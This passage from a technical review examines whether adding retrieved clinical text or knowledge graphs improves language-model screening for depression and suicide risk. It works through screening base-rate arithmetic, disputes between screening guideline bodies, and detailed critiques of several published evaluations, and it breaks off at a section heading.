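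Missing knowledge explains only part of that difference. At each turn, Shin and colleagues compared the disorders a model was considering with those that the evidence so far still allowed. Llama scored 0.40 on this measure, close to GPT 5.4's 0.43. Llama's questions were much worse, at 0.24 against 0.43 on a scale that rewards asking about something useful and unresolved, and it used nearly all of the 20 turns. Retrieved criteria might have given Llama better questions to ask. But it seems to have had more trouble using its knowledge of the disorders than with the knowledge itself, and a passage from the DSM doesn't directly fix that. Medical training didn't help in the Romanian study either, where two models specialised for medicine were among the least accurate and rarely asked for more information.

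Retrieval has more to offer on matters that no model meets in training, such as the referral rules of a particular clinic.

### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose a program screens 10,000 people, of whom 5% are depressed, and has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%. Of the 500 depressed people it flags 400. Of the 9,500 others it wrongly flags 1,900. A flagged person therefore has a 400 in 2,300 chance of being depressed, or about 17%. The general formula is

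PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where PPV is the positive predictive value. The table shows what happens when the program improves or the condition becomes rarer.

| Prevalence | Sensitivity and specificity | True flags | False flags | Cases missed | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 400 | 1,900 | 100 | 17% |
| 5% | 85% | 425 | 1,425 | 75 | 23% |
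| 0.5% | 80% | 40 | 1,990 | 10 | 2% |
| 50% | 80% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 80% |
| 50% | 85% | 4,250 | 750 | 750 | 85% |

The last two rows describe a test set that is half cases, like those used for some published systems. On this set the two programs have accuracies of 80% and 85%, and the same percentages of their flags are correct. In the general population, most of the people they flag are not cases.

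Most of the improvement from 17% to 23% comes from specificity. Raising sensitivity alone to 85% would lift the PPV only to 18%, while raising specificity alone would lift it to 22%. To make flags more trustworthy, grounding mainly has to stop the model from reading symptoms into the ordinary complaints of people who are well. A prompt to find as many symptoms as possible has the opposite effect. For half of all flags to be right, a program with 80% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 96% at 5% prevalence and 99.6% at 0.5%.

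These calculations probably overstate how well the programs would perform in practice. First, the non-cases in a test set are often easy to tell from the cases, because the researchers took them from unrelated forums. Real populations include people who are grieving, ill or short of sleep for other reasons, and specificity among them may well be lower. Second, most published systems classify single posts. If a program wrongly flags 20% of a healthy person's posts, and its errors are independent, someone who writes ten posts has an 89% chance of being flagged at least once. Errors about the same writer tend to repeat, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 20%.

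The same arithmetic applies to the PHQ-9. The USPSTF reports that 7.8% of US adults had a major depressive episode in 2019. At that prevalence, with a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, screening 10,000 adults gives 663 true positives and 1,383 false positives, a PPV of 32%. Fewer people are depressed in a given fortnight than over a year, so the actual PPV would be lower. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care (2025) assumed a prevalence of 11%. Its figures for every 100 people screened are 9 true positives, 13 false positives, 2 missed cases and 76 people correctly cleared.

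Even the 85% depends on how researchers establish the true diagnosis. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product*, a study of patients at US sleep centres, cites a pooled analysis of about 44,500 people. In that analysis, the questionnaire's sensitivity was 0.88 against interviews that allow clinical judgement, but only 0.67 to 0.75 against interviews with a fixed script. An accuracy figure for a language model means little unless readers know how the labels were made.

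A second test can remove most of the false flags. Suppose the 2,300 people flagged in the first row of the table filled in a PHQ-9, and the errors of the two tests were unrelated. The questionnaire would keep 340 of the true flags and 285 of the false ones, so 54% of the remaining flags would be right. In practice the errors would overlap, since a bad month affects both what people post and how they answer a questionnaire. Someone would also have to contact 2,300 people, and one test or the other would miss 160 of the 500 depressed people.

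Low base rates are a much bigger problem for suicide than for depression. The USPSTF's figures for 2019 show 45,390 deaths among roughly 250 million adults, or about 18 per 100,000. If a program with 80% sensitivity and specificity tried to identify adults who would die by suicide within the year, it would be right about roughly one in 1,400 of the people it flagged. Most systems look for suicidal thoughts or plans, which are much more common than deaths, but a specificity that is tolerable for depression can still be too low to be useful for detecting the highest levels of risk.

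### Whether to screen adults at all

Official bodies assessing similar questionnaires disagree about whether to use them to screen everyone. The USPSTF supports doing so and judges the net benefit to be moderate. Its main evidence is 17 trials with 18,437 participants. In eight of them, screening programmes cut the odds of depression about six months later by 40%. The programmes did not significantly reduce average symptom severity.

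The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care recommends against screening adults for depression using questionnaires with a cut-off score. Its *Depression in Adults (Update)* (2025) reports that one trial showed screening probably has little or no effect on symptoms or quality of life, and that two others left the effect very uncertain. The recommendation doesn't apply to people who have a history of depression or whose doctor already suspects it, and the task force still wants doctors to ask patients how they are. The task force made the recommendation a strong one, although it rated the evidence overall as very low in certainty, because it was sure screening would use resources in a system short of mental-health care and had seen no proof of benefit.

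Much of the disagreement is about which trials count as trials of screening. Only four of the American 17 had an unscreened control group. In the rest, everyone filled in the questionnaire and only some clinicians saw the results. Most of the programmes also added help such as care managers. So the American figures largely measure screening together with better care, and they may not apply to a flag without that care.

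The UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC), like Canada, recommends against screening for depression. Its reasons, listed in its *Depression*, include the many people the test would wrongly identify and doubt about whether treating milder depression prevents more severe depression. In May 2026 the UK NSC (2026) opened a consultation, which ran until 3 August, on a review of the evidence since 2020. The reviewers had found three studies of outcomes. The one in the general population showed slightly fewer psychiatric admissions among people who had been screened, but no fewer suicides. The reviewers advised against returning to the topic until significant new evidence appears. In June the committee also repeated its advice against screening for mental-health conditions during and after pregnancy, because the tests' ability "to predict illness was not good" (UK NSC minutes, 2026). The USPSTF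 recommends screening in both periods.

Grounding might resolve part of this dispute by reducing false flags, but it can't show that people fare better after screening identifies them. The case for language models rests more on finding people who would otherwise be missed. The USPSTF estimates that only half of patients with major depression are identified. A program that reads text might find some of the others, but it would also raise many false alarms.

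### What a convincing test would measure

Agreement with a severity label can't show that grounding reduces unsupported inferences, because a model can reach the annotators' label for bad reasons, as all four models did with the house-call post. Raters should instead split each explanation into separate statements about the person, check each one against both the person's own words and the clinical criteria, and count the two kinds of error separately. These counts would show whether retrieval corrects clinical errors without reducing invented facts, as expected from the argument about missing facts.

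The comparison should use the same model and the same posts under at least four conditions: no added text, the criteria pasted in, retrieved passages, and irrelevant text of similar length. All four should include the same instruction to write "not stated". Otherwise an improvement caused by the instruction might be credited to retrieval. Running the test on weak and strong models would show whether g and d shrink together.

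A model can also avoid unsupported statements by making very few statements. The test therefore has to count the well-supported symptoms that the model leaves out, as Presacan and colleagues counted needless abstentions alongside rash diagnoses. Human raters will not settle every case. The two psychiatrists in that study agreed on whether the information was sufficient for 90.4% of notes, but because most notes were sufficient, much of that agreement could have come from chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

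Evaluations need to score whether the evidence supports a diagnosis separately from whether the diagnosis is correct. Shin and colleagues measured how much of the evidence required for its diagnosis each model had gathered, whether or not the diagnosis was correct. Llama reached a wrong diagnosis with sufficient evidence in 30% of interviews, and Qwen3 in 19%. A clinician who checked only whether the evidence fitted the diagnosis would have accepted these wrong diagnoses.

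All of those simulated patients had a disorder, so the study couldn't measure false alarms. To measure them, researchers would have to interview a sample of ordinary people, most of them well, and compare the interviews with the model's flags. With 2,000 people and a prevalence of 5%, only 100 would be depressed, and an estimated sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about eight points, too wide to distinguish reliably between 80% and 85%. The other 1,900 people would give an estimate of specificity, the measure that matters most for false alarms, with a margin of about two points, so the sample could detect a five-point gain in specificity.

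## Experiments that add clinical text to the prompt

To measure what retrieval adds, an experiment has to give one model the same posts twice and change only the material in the prompt. Ge and colleagues came close to this on seven screening tasks, using Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Their standard instructions already defined the levels of each condition, so their test shows what further clinical text adds to those definitions.

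### One model on seven tasks

Three retrievers searched the corpus of diagnostic manuals and medical literature. NaiveRAG compares the person's text with passages, while LightRAG and HippoRAG use a knowledge graph. Qwen3-32B itself extracted the graph's entities and relations, so any misreading of the DSM could later be retrieved as reference material.

The baseline prompt contained worked examples but no retrieved text. Ge and colleagues drew posts at random from each dataset, and three researchers with expertise in mental health wrote an example answer to each. The prompt included as many of these pairs of posts and answers as would fit. The table below also gives the model's zero-shot scores, from a separate experiment in the same paper. Each cell shows weighted F1, with balanced accuracy in brackets.

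| Task and dataset | Average tokens | Zero-shot | Few-shot (baseline) | NaiveRAG | LightRAG | HippoRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide risk, five levels (CSSRS) | 1,600 | 0.494 (0.511) | 0.462 (0.509) | 0.497 (0.517) | 0.517 (0.527) | 0.522 (0.529) |
| Suicide risk, four levels (STRD) | 200 | 0.613 (0.652) | 0.587 (0.649) | 0.584 (0.640) | 0.592 (0.642) | 0.589 (0.644) |
| Suicide risk, two levels (SDCNL) | 200 | 0.672 (0.676) | 0.696 (0.697) | 0.626 (0.644) | 0.655 (0.661) | 0.664 (0.656) |
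| Depression, four levels (DepSeverity) | 100 | 0.662 (0.411) | 0.650 (0.405) | 0.636 (0.393) | 0.639 (0.396) | 0.647 (0.401) |
| Stress, yes or no (Dreaddit) | 100 | 0.798 (0.796) | 0.750 (0.759) | 0.730 (0.725) | 0.734 (0.737) | 0.736 (0.733) |
| Anxiety, yes or no (SWMH) | 200 | 0.777 (0.628) | 0.767 (0.684) | 0.763 (0.665) | 0.765 (0.657) | 0.771 (0.662) |
| Bipolar disorder, yes or no (SWMH) | 200 | 0.623 (0.729) | 0.629 (0.736) | 0.627 (0.722) | 0.616 (0.727) | 0.621 (0.729) |

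On CSSRS, the suicide-risk set with long texts, all three retrievers beat the few-shot baseline. HippoRAG did best, raising weighted F1 from 0.462 to 0.522, which Ge and colleagues report as a 13% improvement. But the few-shot examples had lowered the model's score on this set. Without them it scored 0.494, the best zero-shot weighted F1 among the seven models in the paper. Compared with that score, HippoRAG gained 0.028, LightRAG 0.023 and NaiveRAG 0.003. More than half of each retriever's reported gain therefore only makes up for the drop caused by the examples.

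The zero-shot score may be the fairer baseline. Ge and colleagues describe joining the retrieved snippets to the original task instructions, and they don't mention the few-shot examples there. If the retrieval prompts contained no examples, they differed from the few-shot prompt both in adding the snippets and in leaving out the examples.

A gain of 0.028 in weighted F1 is also small on a set of 500 users. It amounts to about 14 people if weighted F1 moves roughly with accuracy, and the results tables give one score per condition with no margin of error. Changing the model improved balanced accuracy more than adding retrieval did. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, reached 0.549 on CSSRS without retrieval, compared with 0.529 for Qwen3-32B with HippoRAG.

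On the six tasks with short texts, retrieval mostly lowered the scores. Balanced accuracy fell below the few-shot baseline in all 18 comparisons, and weighted F1 fell in 15. Ge and colleagues write that every retriever made the model worse on all six tasks, but weighted F1 rose by negligible amounts in three comparisons, by 0.005 on STRD with LightRAG, 0.002 on STRD with HippoRAG, and 0.004 on the anxiety task with HippoRAG. The largest fall was 0.070, for NaiveRAG on SDCNL. Compared with the zero-shot prompt, the largest losses were on the stress task, where weighted F1 dropped from 0.798 to between 0.730 and 0.736.

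Ge and colleagues attribute the pattern to length. They argue that a long history contains enough detail for the model to connect with clinical knowledge, whereas a short post contains little signal and the retrieved text acts as noise. This is plausible, since three passages from a manual can easily be longer than a 100-token post. But only one of the seven tasks has long texts, and it differs from the others in more than length. Each example is a user's collected posts, and psychiatrists assigned the labels following a clinical scale. Clinical text might help on this task because the labels are more clinical. Rerunning the test with those users' posts cut to 200 tokens would separate the two explanations.

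The graph-based retrievers outperformed NaiveRAG on six of the seven tasks by weighted F1. On CSSRS, LightRAG led by 0.020 and HippoRAG by 0.025. On the six short-text tasks, the graph-based retrievers' advantage was mostly a smaller loss against the few-shot baseline. HippoRAG lost 0.009 on average and NaiveRAG lost 0.019. Ge and colleagues attribute this advantage to the links between symptoms and disorders. Their design can't confirm this, because the graph systems also choose and condense text differently from a plain passage search, and either difference could explain a gap of this size.

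### Which models gain

If retrieval mainly fills gaps in knowledge, weak models should gain more than strong ones. Mashayekhi (2025) tested this with definitions from the ICD-11 in *Developing AI for Mental Health*, a master's thesis at NOVA University in Lisbon. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 87.3% at telling depressed posts from normal ones but rose from 92.5% to 94.3% for suicidal posts. The weaker Mistral-7B lost nearly six points on depression and did not improve on suicidal posts. Adding worked examples to the retrieved text improved both models, but Mashayekhi did not test the examples alone.

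The clearest evidence that weak models gain more from retrieval comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (Gupta, Surolia and colleagues, 2026). All five authors work for the company that makes Wysa, a mental-health chatbot, and they tested six models on messages sent to it. Wysa's therapists had sorted the messages into seven categories, including panic attack, trauma, harm towards others and "no risk". The team used one part of the collection for retrieval and another for testing, so instead of diagnostic criteria, the prompt contained similar messages that clinicians had already labelled.

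Gupta and colleagues report how often each model's answer changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong when they turned retrieval on. Readers can use these counts to calculate the share of errors that retrieval corrected and the share of correct answers that it made wrong.

| Model | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
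| GPT-4.1 nano | 48.3% | 72.7% | 62% | 15% |
| o4-mini | 71.4% | 79.2% | 44% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.1% | 82.6% | 46% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.0% | 77.0% | 46% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.1% | 82.0% | 42% | 7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.5% | 80.1% | 31% | 7% |

The weakest model gained 24 points. The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro were not statistically significant, for different reasons. Retrieval repaired fewer of GPT-5 mini's errors, and it spoiled twice as many of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct answers as it did for most of the others. The repair and spoil rates correspond to r and d in the earlier calculation of when retrieval helps, except that the errors here include every kind of mistake, not only those from missing clinical knowledge. The spoil rate did not fall steadily as models improved. It was 6% or 7% for four models whose accuracy without retrieval ranged from 71%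 to 78%, which gives some support for treating it as roughly constant. However, all six models are now at least a generation old, and both rates may partly reflect instability, since a model sometimes changes its answer after any change to its prompt. Adding irrelevant messages of the same length would have measured this effect.

With retrieval, the share of messages GPT-4.1 nano recognised rose from 2.7% to 50.0% in the category "abuse towards child" and from 16.3% to 73.6% for panic attacks. A model of that size presumably already knows what a panic attack is, so much of what it learned from the retrieved messages was probably where Wysa's therapists draw the lines between their seven categories. That is useful to Wysa, but it is not clinical knowledge in the sense of the DSM. The finding that the models agreed with one another more often when they had retrieval also needs careful interpretation,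 because models that see the same labelled examples will tend to copy the same labels, right or wrong.

The gains also came with more false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 9.9% of harmless messages without retrieval and 24.8% with it. Gupta and colleagues consider more false alarms acceptable because Wysa sends flagged messages to further review. Where most people are well and nobody has agreed to do that review, an increase of this size would make false alarms far outnumber the true flags.

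### Retrieval compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, the main alternative to retrieval, changes the model instead of the prompt. *A Systematic Evaluation of LLM Strategies for Mental Health Text Analysis* (Kermani, Perez-Rosas and Metsis, 2025) compared the two using Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, a small open model from Meta. The tasks were to assign tweets to one of six emotions and to sort Reddit posts from the SWMH dataset into depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder or suicidal thoughts.

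| Method | Accuracy, emotions | Accuracy, mental-health conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 91% | 80% |
| Zero-shot prompting | 49% | 68% |
| Retrieval | 47% | 56% |
| Few-shot prompting | 39% | 45% |

Fine-tuning did best by a wide margin, and retrieval did worse than a zero-shot prompt. In the suicide class, the fine-tuned model identified 75% of the posts, the zero-shot prompt 56% and the retrieval system 35%. The largest drop was in the depression class, from 84% with the zero-shot prompt to 36% with retrieval.

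Ge and colleagues describe the system as retrieving clinical documents, but Kermani and colleagues report that they stored the labelled training posts and retrieved the three most similar to each new one. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using the same labelled posts and doesn't test the effect of adding clinical text. Training on all the posts worked better than retrieving three of them. This conflicts with the result from Wysa, where retrieved examples helped the weakest model most. One possible reason is that therapists had judged Wysa's messages one by one, while the SWMH labels come from the forum in which a post appeared, so a retrieved post's label may be a poor guide to its content.

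Kermani and colleagues report that their system was right 64% of the time when it retrieved highly relevant posts and 31% of the time when retrieval was poor. They conclude that performance depends on the quality of retrieval. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because posts with clear, typical wording are easier both to match and to classify. Even the 64% is below the 68% that the same model reached on the mental-health posts without retrieval, although they don't say which of their two datasets the 64% and 31% come from.

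The results also contradict their suggestion that fine-tuning helped more with emotions because a larger training set makes it more effective. The emotion set is the smaller of the two, with 20,000 tweets against 54,412 posts, yet fine-tuning improved on zero-shot prompting by 42 points there and by only 12 on the larger set. More likely, the emotion labels follow conventions that a model can't guess from a short prompt. With zero-shot prompting, the model found only 9% of the tweets labelled "fear".

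Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Depression Detection on Social Media with DSM-V Guided RAG*, combined retrieval with fine-tuning. They wrote a knowledge base of 329 entries derived from the DSM, had experts review it, and retrieved the relevant criteria for each post. The model was a fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion parameters. In the abstract, they report that the retrieval module and the fine-tuned model together did better than the comparison settings on three balanced social-media datasets "under the current experimental protocol".

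The abstract gives no figures and credits the gain to retrieval and fine-tuning together. Separating their effects requires testing the original model and the fine-tuned model, each with and without DSM entries. The difference between the two fine-tuned conditions is the gain from adding retrieval to fine-tuning. Comparing the full system with the original model would be almost useless for measuring retrieval's effect, because fine-tuning alone added 12 to 42 points in Kermani and colleagues' study, while the retrievers that Ge and colleagues tested changed weighted F1 by at most 0.07 in either direction.

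Still, Li and colleagues might have found a real benefit from retrieval. Their model is small, so it probably has more to learn from the DSM than Qwen3-32B does. Short entries that experts have checked should also be cleaner than passages cut from a manual. If Li and colleagues also trained the model with retrieved entries in its prompts, it could have learned when to use them, which prompting alone does not guarantee.

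*Neurosymbolic Retrievers for Retrieval-augmented Generation* (2026) compares a system that follows a knowledge graph and runs on a 3-billion-parameter model with MentalLLaMA-33B, a far larger model specialised for mental health. Their accuracies on depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress are within 1.3 points of each other. This is interesting for anyone short of computing power, but the two systems differ in size and training as well as retrieval, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of retrieval.

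Oh, Kim and Choi (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps*, avoided this problem by fine-tuning one model and then changing only the retrieval. They trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 on counselling questions and answers, and retrieved passages from 40 guideline documents on coping, psychological education and safety. The model answered people's questions about mental health, so the study bears on screening only indirectly. Automatic judges rated its answers slightly more specific (3.97 against 3.92) but slightly worse overall (4.12 against 4.15) when three passages were added to every prompt, though differences that small could be noise.

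The more relevant result came from questions designed to provoke unsafe answers. With retrieval always on, the model failed more often, mainly by giving inappropriate content about therapy and by making assumptions about the person asking, which are much like unsupported inferences in a screen. Oh and colleagues then let the system retrieve only when a question touched on safety or when the model rated its own first draft as needing more information or coping advice. This avoided the extra failures, but the system retrieved for only 9% of the ordinary questions and 7.5% of the provocative ones, so most answers came from the model without retrieval. Fine-tuning brought no clear benefit here either. The original model had the highest overall score, 4.39, although judges flagged 4% of its answers for medical advice and none of the fine-tuned model's.

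### Richer wording, same label

Almost all of these scores measure only the labels. To see how retrieval affects the reasons for a label, Ge and colleagues printed Qwen3-32B's explanations for one user in the CSSRS set. Psychiatrists had marked this user's risk as "behavior", the second-highest level, and the model gave the same label under all three methods (zero-shot, few-shot and retrieval).

The zero-shot explanation only lists quotations, numbering each as a symptom. With retrieval, the model grouped its quotations under headings such as "feelings of worthlessness", "existential despair" and "suicidal ideation". Ge and colleagues judge the explanation with retrieval the most sophisticated and clinically aligned of the three. They highlight the model's reading of "I just want to go away" as suicidal ideation, which they call a deeper inference.

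The sentence can express suicidal thoughts, but it can also mean wanting to leave home. In the part of the posts that the paper prints, the user talks about not wanting to be at home and about a woman who offers trips out of pity. The user also wrote of no longer seeing a point in living, which is much closer to a wish to be dead, the lowest level of suicidal thought on the Columbia scale. With retrieval, the model put that remark under "existential despair", which corresponds to no level of the scale, and used the more ambiguous sentence as its evidence of suicidal thoughts. The few-shot version had put the remark about living under "suicidal ideation", where it belongs, though it also included a fear that other people would get angry and leave.

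The few-shot explanation also quotes the user saying they play the guitar when the urge to self-harm comes. The version with retrieval joins fragments of the same remarks with an ellipsis and leaves out the guitar. A clinician would want to know about the guitar playing because it is one way the person copes.

Retrieval did sometimes make the clinical vocabulary more accurate. The zero-shot list wrongly includes childhood abuse as a symptom, whereas the version with retrieval has a heading for family conflict and trauma. But each heading is also a further claim about the person, and a reader can't tell from the polished wording which claims the text supports. Ge and colleagues say they offer these cases as illustrations because checking explanations systematically is expensive.

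In the paper's other case, the house-call post, all four models were given retrieved clinical material but still listed the husband's misery as the writer's sadness. Ge and colleagues print no answers to that post without retrieval, so the case shows that clinical text failed to prevent the error, but not whether it caused it. Their few-shot prompt for anxiety may encourage this kind of error. One of its worked examples gives "Suffering from anxiety disorders" as the right response to a post in which someone feels overwhelmed. The response quotes the post accurately, but feeling overwhelmed is not a disorder.

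A model's clinical language can go well beyond the evidence. *MHINDR* (Aggarwal, Thukral and Chatterjee, 2025), which has no reference labels, used Llama 3.1 to classify Reddit users' disorders by DSM-5 criteria and then summarise each user for a mental-health practitioner. The summary of one sample user matches the symptoms to seven disorders: major depression, generalised anxiety, social anxiety, three personality disorders and schizophrenia. The themes it draws from the same person's posts are self-doubt, low self-esteem, feelings of inadequacy, social anxiety, depression and unemployment. None of these is a reason to suspect schizophrenia, which requires delusions, hallucinations or disorganised speech.

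The evidence on duration is weaker still, since only 10.65% of the posts referred explicitly to time, yet the system summarised how problems developed over time for 92.46% of users. The sample user's summary of this development is based on two posts, written 14 days apart, in which the person mentions five years of poor mental health. The overall summary nevertheless describes a worsening course "with periods of remission and relapse". Aggarwal and colleagues didn't compare any of this with a clinician's view or with the same model working without the DSM.

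### A better judgement can lower the score

Weak labels limit what any of the label scores can establish. Kermani and colleagues print a sample from SWMH whose writer is worried that a friend is suicidal and asks what to do. Its label is "Suicide Watch", the name of the forum. A model that assigns this label gets full credit, but if the label means that the writer is suicidal, the model has made an unsupported inference like the one about the husband. SWMH also contains no group of people known to be well, and Kermani and colleagues' four categories are all conditions. Sorting posts among them differs from screening, in which most people have none of the conditions.

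Mashayekhi's thesis reports similar problems among the model's errors. One post is labelled "normal" although its writer doubts that they can live long. Another is labelled "depression" although its writer is celebrating having eaten a full meal. Mashayekhi says the meal post came from a user with depressive symptoms, but the post itself doesn't show them, so "normal" is a reasonable answer from the text alone.

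This makes the losses on short texts harder to interpret. Suppose that adding DSM passages made a model stricter, so that it called a post severe only if the post showed five symptoms lasting two weeks. Almost none of DepSeverity's 100-token posts could meet that standard, so the model would answer "minimum" nearly every time. Its weighted F1 and balanced accuracy would approach 0.61 and 0.25, the scores of a program that always answers "minimum". Without retrieval, Qwen3-32B scored 0.650 and 0.405 in the few-shot test. The stricter model would score lower on both measures, although it would make fewer claims that the posts don't support.

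Nothing suggests that this happened to Qwen3-32B, whose scores on DepSeverity barely changed. Counts of errors by class would settle the question, but Ge and colleagues report only overall scores. If retrieval had mostly moved posts from "severe" towards "minimum", caution could explain part of the loss. If it had moved them the other way, the clinical text was leading the model to find symptoms. Gupta and colleagues give results by class for messages but not for DSM passages. In those results, retrieval led several models to flag more of the harmless messages as risky.

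## Experiments that add a knowledge graph

Ge and colleagues found that graph-based retrievers beat plain passage search on most tasks, but their design couldn't show whether the graph's links were the reason. Any benefit also depends on how much of a psychiatric graph's content the models have already learned.

### An exam drawn from PrimeKG

Liu and colleagues built a multiple-choice test, MHGraphBench, from PrimeKG's 4,621 links (triples) for 42 hand-picked psychiatric disorders. Software wrote the questions, and 15 language models had to answer each with a single letter.

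| Task | Questions | Score without any knowledge | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an entity's type | 1,847 | 72% | 98.5% |
| Find the odd one out among five entities | 2,000 | 20% | 92.4% |
| Say whether a triple is true | 4,000 | 50% | 64.4% |
| Name the types of entity a relation joins | 7 | n/a | 100% |
| Classify the link between a drug and a disorder | 1,634 | 48% | 58.6% |
| Two-hop verification | 1,200 | about 50% | 62.1% |
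| Two-hop selection | 1,200 | 25% or more | 65.6% |
| Verification with text snippets | 1,200 | about 50% | 71.4% |
| Selection with text snippets | 1,200 | 25% or more | 67.6% |

The third column shows what a program could score by guessing or by always giving the same answer. These scores follow from the counts that Liu and colleagues publish. For example, 1,326 of the 1,847 entities are genes or proteins, so always answering "gene or protein" scores 72% on the first task.

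The five GPT models did best overall. They named an entity's type correctly 97% to 98% of the time but did much worse at saying whether a drug is indicated for a disorder, contraindicated, used off-label or not linked to it. GPT-5.2 did best on this task, with 58.6%. The graph has only 844 drug links of the first three kinds, so unless some questions repeat a pair, the answer to at least 790 of the 1,634 questions is "none". Always answering "none" would then score at least 48%, at most about ten points below GPT-5.2.

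The lowest scores are harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model, scored 6.6% on naming entity types, where random guessing among five options would give 20%. Ignorance alone doesn't explain a score that far below chance. Liu and colleagues point out that a model can lose marks by failing to give a clear letter, even if it knows the answer.

### What the snippets added

Each two-hop question links a drug to one disorder and that disorder to another. The model must decide whether the drug also has a particular link to the second disorder (verification) or choose which kind of link it has (selection). The two given links don't determine either answer. For example, a drug that treats depression may or may not treat panic disorder, even if the two disorders are linked. These tasks therefore depend heavily on recall.

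Liu and colleagues ran both tasks again with snippets in the prompt. The software copied up to 220 characters from each field of PrimeKG's descriptive text and blanked out words such as "contraindication" that would have revealed the answer.

| Model | Verification | Verification with snippets | Selection | Selection with snippets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.6% | 71.4% | 64.0% | 61.5% |
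| GPT-4o | 62.1% | 68.8% | 54.3% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.2% | 61.1% | 65.6% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.2% | 60.0% | 60.8% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 50.3% | 59.7% | 59.8% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.5% | 61.3% | 59.0% | 50.1% |

All six models gained between 7 and 14 points on verification. Four had started at about 50%, the score a model would get by giving every question the same answer. On selection, GPT-4.1 lost 2.5 points (30 of 1,200 questions), which could be noise. Qwen2.5-32B lost nearly nine points, too many to be chance. The selection questions use the same drugs and disorders as the verification questions, so similar snippets helped this model on verification and hurt it on selection.

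The snippets are passages of text, so the experiment is another test of text retrieval. The links couldn't go into the prompt because they are the answer key.

The exam also has little to do with screening, since it contains no patients or posts and scores agreement with PrimeKG. About 77% of the triples link a disorder to a protein. Only 82 link a disorder to a phenotype such as a symptom, fewer than two per disorder.

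### A graph of the DSM as a guide to diagnosis

Yuan, Tamo and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Evidence-Guided LLMs to Enhance Trustworthy Depression Diagnosis*, built a graph closer to what a screening system needs. They extracted triples from the DSM-5, including the exclusion rules that PrimeKG has no edge type for. Their prompt has a model list the patient's symptoms, use the graph to find the three disorders that match best, check whether the patient meets the criteria for each, check the exclusions, and then give a diagnosis with reasons.

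They tested this on 1,339 dialogues between clinicians and patients, and compared it with asking directly for a diagnosis and with prompting the model to reason step by step. The table shows the accuracy of each method.

| Model | Direct request | Step-by-step reasoning | Graph-guided steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 76% | 88% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75% | 70% | 77% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 31% | 46% | 76% |
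| MedLlama-8B | 65% | 69% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 21% | 11% | 29% |

The graph-guided prompt did better than the direct request with every model, though by only two or three points for Claude and MedLlama. All three prompts included the DSM-5 criteria, so the experiment can't show what the criteria add. It also can't separate the effect of the graph from that of the five steps, because the graph-guided prompt introduced both.

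The labels are also a problem, because the experts who annotated the dialogues marked symptoms, severity and suicide risk but not diagnoses. Yuan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, apply the DSM-5 criteria to the experts' symptom lists, and treated its answers as correct. Gemini's 88% is its rate of agreement with GPT-4o-mini. A model prompted to go through the criteria in order should agree more often with these labels, because GPT-4o-mini also produced them by applying the criteria.

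A second dataset has proper labels, but for conditions such as asthma, pneumonia and conjunctivitis. On its 235 test dialogues, the new prompt raised Claude's accuracy from 57% to 69% and Gemini's from 71% to 75%. The DSM has no criteria for asthma, so knowledge from a DSM graph can't explain these gains. They more likely came from the procedure of listing symptoms, comparing candidate diagnoses and ruling some out, which a designer can put in a prompt without building a graph.

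Accuracy also varied with the patient's age, averaging 62% for patients aged 18 to 25 and 50% for those aged 46 to 60 across all models and prompts. Yuan and colleagues don't break these figures down by prompt, so it's unclear whether the graph narrowed the gap.

### A confidence score that never checks the patient

Yuan and colleagues also used their graph to score each diagnosis. A language model splits the reasoning into separate claims and compares each with triples from the graph. A claim gets 2 points if the DSM supports it, 1 if it goes somewhat beyond the DSM, 0 if nothing in the graph matches and −1 if the DSM contradicts it. The software multiplies the points by a measure of how closely the claim matches the triples, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

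KAS = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

KAS stands for knowledge attribution score. A second score, LCS, runs from 0 to 3 and rates whether the reasoning follows the DSM's rules on symptom counts and exclusions. The final confidence score is

DCS = 0.75 × KAS + 0.25 × LCS / 3

KAS depends on a total, so it rises with the number of claims. Suppose a diagnosis rests on four claims that the DSM supports, each with a match of 0.5. Together they score 4, which gives a KAS of 0.98. A fifth claim that contradicts the DSM, also with a match of 0.5, lowers the KAS only to 0.97. A claim that matches nothing does not lower it. In Yuan and colleagues' results, three-quarters of the outputs had a KAS above 0.94.

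The scoring also checks claims against the DSM, not the dialogue. "The patient has lost interest in friends" matches the triple that lists loss of interest as a symptom of depression, whether or not the patient said so. The models that attributed the husband's misery to the writer of the house-call post would have earned points for "sadness". So the score can detect errors of clinical knowledge but not invented facts about a person.

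Yuan and colleagues did find higher scores for diagnoses that agreed with GPT-4o-mini's labels. They also present an example of the score working as intended, in which a model wrongly diagnosed depression from four symptoms, none of them low mood or loss of interest. The KAS was 0.582 and the LCS was 0, and they report a final score of 0.291, which weights the two equally. With the weights they settled on, this invalid diagnosis would score 0.44.

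### A graph that sets the questions

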